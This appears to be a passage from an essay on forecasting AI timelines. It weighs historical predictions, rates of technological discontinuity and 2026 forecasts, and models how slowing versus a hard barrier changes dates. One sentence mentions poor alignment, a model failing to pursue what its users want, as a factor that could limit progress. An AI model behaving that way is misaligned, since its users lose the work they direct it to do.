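Simon missed all four deadlines. His colleague Newell had been more careful. In a 1955 survey of the problems of chess, quoted by Dreyfus, Newell found the proposed mechanisms so complicated that "it is impossible to predict whether they will work". Simon made his forecast two years later, after the Los Alamos program had beaten a beginner.

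Gelernter's forecast that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963 had an even shorter deadline. He wrote that almost no expert would dispute it, and recalled that three years earlier most people had not expected his geometry program to exist by 1960. But their mistake about the geometry program was weak evidence for his forecast about number theory. Machines did not begin to produce proofs that interest number theorists until the 2020s.

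Armstrong and colleagues compare Dreyfus's paper with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM expected ten people to make a significant advance on language, abstraction or another such problem in one summer. They were leading experts, and they had divided the problem into parts, which usually makes a forecast more reliable. Dreyfus was an outsider who contradicted the experts. The Dartmouth forecast therefore looked more reliable, but Dreyfus's turned out to be better.

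Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and with giving good reasons, such as the ambiguity of language. They think he went too far in suggesting that the boundary was near and that progress would need non-digital machines. He did not say when progress would reach the boundary or at what level of ability, so nobody can score this prediction exactly. The first evidence against it came from chess, where Greenblatt's program beat Dreyfus himself within about two years.

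Critics of this favorable verdict object that Dreyfus always predicted failure, so he was bound to be right sometimes. They have a point, since anyone who answered "no" to all four of Simon's predictions and to Gelernter's would have been right five times out of five without knowing anything about AI. To show skill, a forecaster has to distinguish tasks that machines will soon do from tasks that will take longer.

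Dreyfus did distinguish them when he rated the prospects of his four areas. Reading typed pages and playing checkers, whose prospects he rated good, came first. Kurzweil's reading machine arrived in 1976, and a program won the world checkers title in 1994, after the human champion withdrew because of illness. Chess, whose prospects he rated slight, followed in 1997. Good everyday translation, which he thought impossible, came in the 2010s, as did recognizing photographs and playing Go. Dreyfus was wrong that some of these tasks were impossible, but he had the order roughly right, apart from Go.

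That order was not obvious in the 1950s. Armstrong and colleagues point out that people then had no reason to think analyzing an English sentence was much harder than the mathematics computers already did. Dreyfus therefore deserves more credit than someone who always predicts failure and is sometimes right by chance, though the evidence covers only one forecaster and a handful of tasks.

Later experts did not do obviously better than Simon. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 about when human-level AI would arrive. Among predictions of dates up to 2100, the experts' were about as scattered as everyone else's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made.

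Ray Kurzweil, who mostly extended exponential trends in computing, had a better record on nearer-term questions. Nine volunteers checked the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009, and 42 percent of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". This is respectable for fairly specific predictions, but many of them depended on steady improvements in hardware, which require sustained effort more than insight.

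### How often trends break

Forecasters can also check how often past technological trends have broken. AI Impacts investigated 38 trends and found that 12, or 32 percent, contained at least one large and robust discontinuity. A large discontinuity equals at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and a robust one is a clear departure from the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts ten events that produced such discontinuities. One of the most extreme was the arrival of nuclear weapons, which added roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

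The 32 percent is too high for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed likely to contain a leap. The essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* criticizes this selection. It considers 50 technologies, finds big discontinuities in 12, and estimates that about four of the 50, or 8 percent, would meet AI Impacts' standard. The chance of a leap in any one decade is far lower than either percentage. Even AI Impacts' trends averaged only one large, robust leap per thousand years, although this average includes long early periods with poor data.

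AI Impacts also found no leaps in the two AI trends it measured. The best chess program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet's error rate in 2012 was also no more than ten years ahead of its trend, but the ImageNet contest had only two years of earlier results, which is hardly enough to define a trend.

The 32 percent and 8 percent figures cannot serve as base rates for barriers, because both studies count only upward leaps and leave out trends that stop, however long they stay flat. AI Impacts found at least seven leaps in the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic, each equal to more than ten years of progress, yet passengers have crossed more slowly since Concorde's last flights in 2003. The early pyramids raised the height of structures by the equivalent of more than a thousand years of progress, but the Great Pyramid's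 record then stood for about 3,800 years.

To estimate how often trends stall, someone would have to choose trends without knowing how they turned out and decide how long a pause must last to count as a stall.

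## How forecasts allow for slowing and stalling

Nobody has a good estimate of how often trends stall, but anyone who forecasts AI progress has to assume something about it. Slowing and barriers affect a forecast differently. Suppose, for example, that the best AI system has a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. To reach a work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow to 125 times its current length, which takes about seven doublings, or 28 months.

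Now suppose that each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. The first n doublings then take

4 × (1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2

months, and the horizon reaches a work-year after 51 months. Suppose instead that the doubling time stays at four months, but there is a 10 percent chance each year that progress hits a barrier and stops for good. The chance of getting through 28 months without hitting one is 0.9^(28/12), or 78 percent. In those cases the horizon reaches a work-year on the original date, and in the other 22 percent it never does.

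| Assumption | Median time to a work-year | Chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 28 months | 100% |
| Each doubling takes 20% longer | 51 months | 100% |
| 10% yearly chance of a barrier | 28 months | 78% |
| Both | 51 months | 64% |

Slowing moves the median later, while a possible barrier enlarges the tail, the share of outcomes that come very late or never. Even a 25 percent yearly chance of a barrier would leave the median at 28 months. Above about 26 percent, progress would more likely than not stop before the problem is solved, so there would be no median date. The last row is lower than the third because slower progress leaves more time for a barrier to appear.

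An average can hide the difference too. If there is at most one barrier, and it delays progress for ten years instead of forever, the average time in the third row is 54 months. That is close to the 51 months in the second row, although most outcomes in the third row still come at 28 months.

The horizon in the second row has no ceiling. If it followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours, it would reach a work-year (2,000 hours) only four months later. A ceiling of 2,200 hours would delay it by 14 months, and with a ceiling below 2,000 it would never reach a work-year. A gradual limit therefore only delays the forecast date if it is above the goal, but prevents the goal from being reached, as a barrier would, if it is below.

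Real horizons also depend heavily on the type of task and the success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50 percent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but only hours or days at 90 percent reliability.

### Forecasts and scenarios in 2026

The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts with a computer model, which it revised in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines predictions from anyone who takes part. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026),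 published by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, presents scenarios instead of a forecast.

| Forecast | Date | What it covers | Result | Treatment of a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | August 2026 | AI that a leading company would sooner keep than its human programmers | One author: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Left to judgment |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Part of a separate question about whether it will happen |
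| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 | Left to each forecaster |
| Ord | February 2026 | Pace of AI progress | Appreciable slowing from 2027 | Not modeled |
| Hobbs and colleagues | February 2026 | Software tasks AI can do in 2030 with 50% success | 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows | A separate scenario without a probability |
| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | AI abilities by 2030 | Anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration | Included without a probability |

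### The AI Futures Project's model

The December 2025 version, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, extends METR's time horizons until they are long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers. Users can choose whether successive doublings get easier, stay equally hard or get harder. The researchers prefer the first option because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, which would require the horizon to become infinite at some point. In the work-year example, if each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 21 months and become infinite after 40 months.

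Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that assuming all doublings are equally hard delayed his forecast date by five years, to 2034. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, as it had recently, the forecast date was 2030.

The model also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and includes diminishing returns to research. The model behind *AI 2027* had implicitly assumed that better software never gets harder to find. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can replace programmers moved the forecast date about two years later.

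These changes all concern slowing, and none of the three options includes a sudden stop. Kokotajlo wondered whether to represent new methods as a yearly chance that the slope changes. A barrier could be modeled the same way, as a yearly chance that the slope falls to zero. Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, because developers had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. But he took two possible limits seriously: that models do not keep learning after training, and that they need far more data than people do.

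The researchers mostly allow for the unexpected by adjusting the model's results by hand. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and training data might run short. He also moved the date by which he was 90 percent confident from 2062 to 2085. His 10 percent date was mid-2027, so the range between the two ran from five years before his median to more than fifty years after it. Kokotajlo left a 6 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still not exist in 2050.

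The August 2026 update adds two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, a gain of 100 percent, and that this gain was doubling every five months. He thought AI could replace the programmers once it made them 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900 percent. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date around May 2028. If each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last, it would take 29 months. If there were instead a 10 percent chance each year of hitting a barrier, the chance of reaching May 2028 without hitting one would be 83 percent.

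Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But each method extends a recent trend, and a barrier could end all three trends at once. The methods' agreement is therefore almost no evidence about whether the trends will continue, though it is good evidence about the date if they do.

The third author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70 percent chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, which he cut to 60 and 80. Adding only a one-in-eight chance that the milestone never arrives would have produced roughly the same numbers. Halstead listed reasons to expect faster and slower progress, including the possibility that unreliable judgment or poor alignment (a model's failure to pursue what its users want) would limit how much programmers gain from AI, but he did not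 describe the adjustment as a barrier.

All of these August forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out regulation and voluntary pauses. Either could delay the milestone even if the model is right about the technology.

The project's dates have also moved with recent news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that in 2026 the first two moved theirs earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for replacing programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. That is reasonable for a median, because recent progress is evidence about the rate of progress. The estimated chance of an abrupt barrier should change much less, because progress can look normal until the barrier is reached.

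### Surveys and prediction websites

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. It then asked when this would happen, if it did.

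This format suits barriers well because it separates the question of whether AGI will arrive from the question of when. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057, several years after the reported median of 2050. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, but their median year was 2047.

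The remaining 20 percent covers other outcomes besides a permanent barrier. AGI might arrive after 2100, cost too much to meet the definition, or be banned, or the panel might disagree about whether it exists. A barrier that researchers overcome by 2080 would count as a late arrival, outside this 20 percent.

The experts' forecasts of METR's 80 percent horizon imply that progress would slow sharply. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. But they gave only even odds of 8 hours by 2030, so each doubling after 2026 would take two and a half to three years. A small risk of a barrier can't explain the slowdown, because it would hardly move the median. Many of the experts must have expected slower progress, or didn't base their answers on the trend. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview,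 published before the survey closed, was already close to their forecast for the end of 2026.

On July 26, 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus's list of AGI questions were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first question requires one system to pass a Turing test, do well on Winograd schemas and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The second requires a harder Turing test and enough skill with robots to assemble a model car, so part of the four-year gap may reflect slower progress in robotics. Metaculus users spread their probability over possible dates, so those who expect a barrier can put more of it on very late dates, but the median barely moves unless many users do the same.

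### Slowing on a schedule

Ord expects scaling to contribute only half as much to progress as before. On the growth rates he used, computing power supplies 56 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings, so halving its contribution would slow total growth by 28 percent. In the work-year example, the doubling time would rise from four months to about five and a half, and the forecast date would move from 28 months away to 39. Ord gave no probability, and his argument does not require progress to stop.

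In December 2025, Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Companies had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning unusually fast, and they would have to stop doing so once it took up most of their training compute. Hobbs and colleagues give growth rates of tenfold a year for reinforcement learning compute and fourfold for total training compute. At these rates, if reinforcement learning starts with a tenth of the total, it will take up all of the total in two and a half years. Its growth will then fall from 3.3 doublings a year to 2.

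Forecasters can estimate when such a slowdown would happen because they know roughly how much computing power companies can buy. They might get the year wrong, or a new method might make up for the loss. Neither measure of overall progress had slowed by late 2026. But forecasters have a mechanism and a date to check, which they rarely have for a barrier.

### Scenarios that separate stalling from slowing

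The OECD paper has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the stalling scenario, METR's software horizon doubles once more and then stays at that level until 2030. In the slowing scenario, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last. The slowing scenario includes two-day tasks, which would take a person more than a working week because the paper counts days as 24 hours.

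The paper's evidence runs to October 2025, when the best measured horizon was a little over two hours, and its stall scenario reaches a maximum of about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, measured on METR's newer tasks, passed that level in November, three months before the paper appeared. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level. The paper mentions that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A stall scenario therefore needs to specify when the stall begins as well as its shape, because a scenario that always assumes the stall begins now will be wrong until a stall occurs.

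Hobbs and colleagues illustrate stalling with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off at about 500 knots. They illustrate slowing with antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and less often once they had found the easy ones. These examples almost reverse the usual distinction between slowing toward a limit and stopping at a barrier. Aircraft stopped getting faster because drag made each further gain too expensive for airlines, although engineers could build faster planes. Antibiotic discovery slowed because researchers were running out of things to find with existing methods, which is more like a barrier. So a gradual rise in cost can end in a stall, and running out of discoveries from one method can look like slowing if other work continues.

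In the OECD's stall scenario, progress may stall because of a technical limit, a fall in investment, public caution or government policy. The scenario therefore covers more than a barrier, and more than anything in the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, which exclude policy. Most of the nine experts interviewed expected abilities in 2030 to match the scenario in which progress slows or the one in which it continues, but some also found a halt plausible.

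The paper concludes that the evidence is too weak to rule out any scenario, and it assigns no probabilities. This is honest, but it gives a government little help in deciding how much to spend preparing for each one, because a 2 percent chance of a stall and a 40 percent chance could both count as plausible.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a similarly wide range. Its agreement with the OECD paper adds little evidence, because its writing team contributed to that paper and Bengio was one of the nine experts. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has only three technological paths, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, so readers have to treat a stall as an extreme case of slowing.

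### Symbolic AI as a reference case

Hobbs and colleagues cite past "winters" in AI as a reason to take a stall seriously. Symbolic AI is a natural comparison for today's systems because it had the same goal and is the only approach to general AI that historians can follow from early success to replacement. Its leading researchers, like today's, were confident and based their forecasts on a run of successes. Most did not recognize the obstacle until they had spent years on it. If today's methods lack an ability that more training can't supply, as LeCun and Marcus believe, their developers may be in much the same position.

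There are three good objections to the comparison with symbolic AI. Outside chess, symbolic AI researchers had few measurements of how performance rose with effort, whereas scaling laws have been tested over many orders of magnitude. Symbolic AI also needed a separate program for nearly every task, so success at algebra was little evidence about translation. One language model can now do both, along with many tasks that critics had named as obstacles. Finally, as Papert argued, many early projects were too small to reveal much about the limits of computers.

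The objections weaken the comparison with Cyc but don't rule it out. No scaling law predicts when a model will learn to do a year of research. Broad success is evidence against a nearby barrier, but Cyc's builders also added knowledge steadily for decades without reaching the ability they wanted.

The choice of examples is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a probability. People cite symbolic AI because it stalled, but someone who chose chess programs would see about fifty years of steady gains. A fairer method is to count stalls over the whole history of AI. Suppose progress was rapid from 1956 to 1966, from 1980 to 1987 and since 2012, and that a stall ended each of the first two periods. Two stalls in 31 years of rapid progress is a rate of about 6.5 percent a year, which gives a 14 percent chance of a stall within the 28 months of the example.

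This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two events. A standard 95 percent range for the yearly rate runs from about 1 to 23 percent, so the chance over 28 months could be anywhere from 2 to 42 percent. The dates are also debatable, and funding cuts and the collapse of a hardware market contributed to the two stalls. The count suggests that a forecaster should not set the chance of a barrier at zero, but it doesn't support making a stall the most likely outcome over the next two years.

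### How long a stall might last

History is more useful for estimating how long a stall will last, because there is little other evidence. The loss of confidence in British AI after the Lighthill report lasted almost a decade. Stalls in the particular fields Dreyfus discussed lasted longer, between about 10 and 65 years, with a median of 35 if Go and chess count separately. AI as a whole recovered faster because researchers could move to other problems. A forecast for a specific ability should therefore allow for a longer delay than a forecast for AI in general.

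The length of a stall has no effect on the median in the work-year example, but it determines the late dates. With a 22 percent chance of a barrier, the slowest tenth of outcomes all involve one. The date by which the forecaster is 90 percent confident is about 12 years away if a stall lasts ten years, and 37 years away if it lasts 35. Lifland's median and 90 percent date are more than fifty years apart, which is a wide gap, but stalls have lasted that long.

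The field now has far more people and money, which could shorten a stall, though how much depends on what is missing. If the chance of a breakthrough each year is proportional to the number of researchers, a hundred times as many researchers would turn a 35-year stall into one of about four months. If researchers often try the same ideas, so that the chance rises only with the square root of their number, the stall would last three and a half years. If they have to wait for something that extra researchers can't speed up, it would still last 35 years.

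Image recognition lacked cheap computing power and large collections of photographs for more than twenty years, and a rich company might have supplied both sooner. But a 300-fold rise in spending on machine translation in the 1950s did not solve the problem of ambiguous words, and most of the new researchers worked on dictionaries and rules. Extra researchers help most when they try different approaches, but they have little reason to do so in a field with one very successful method.

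Funding might also fall during a stall, as it did in the 1970s. Today's investment depends on expected profits, so disappointing models could cause a sudden drop. But even a 90 percent cut from the $725 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026 would leave over $70 billion a year, far more than AI research had in the 1970s. Revenue from existing products would also continue, at least for a while.

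AI assistance is the one advantage with no counterpart in the 1960s. Agents can write code, run experiments and test many variations of an idea, which should shorten any stall that requires a long search among known possibilities. They have contributed less to choosing research directions, and finding a new method may depend on that choice. Kokotajlo expects new methods to follow soon after AI takes over most AI research. His argument works if automation arrives before the barrier. Otherwise, researchers will have to get past the barrier with assistants that have also stopped improving.
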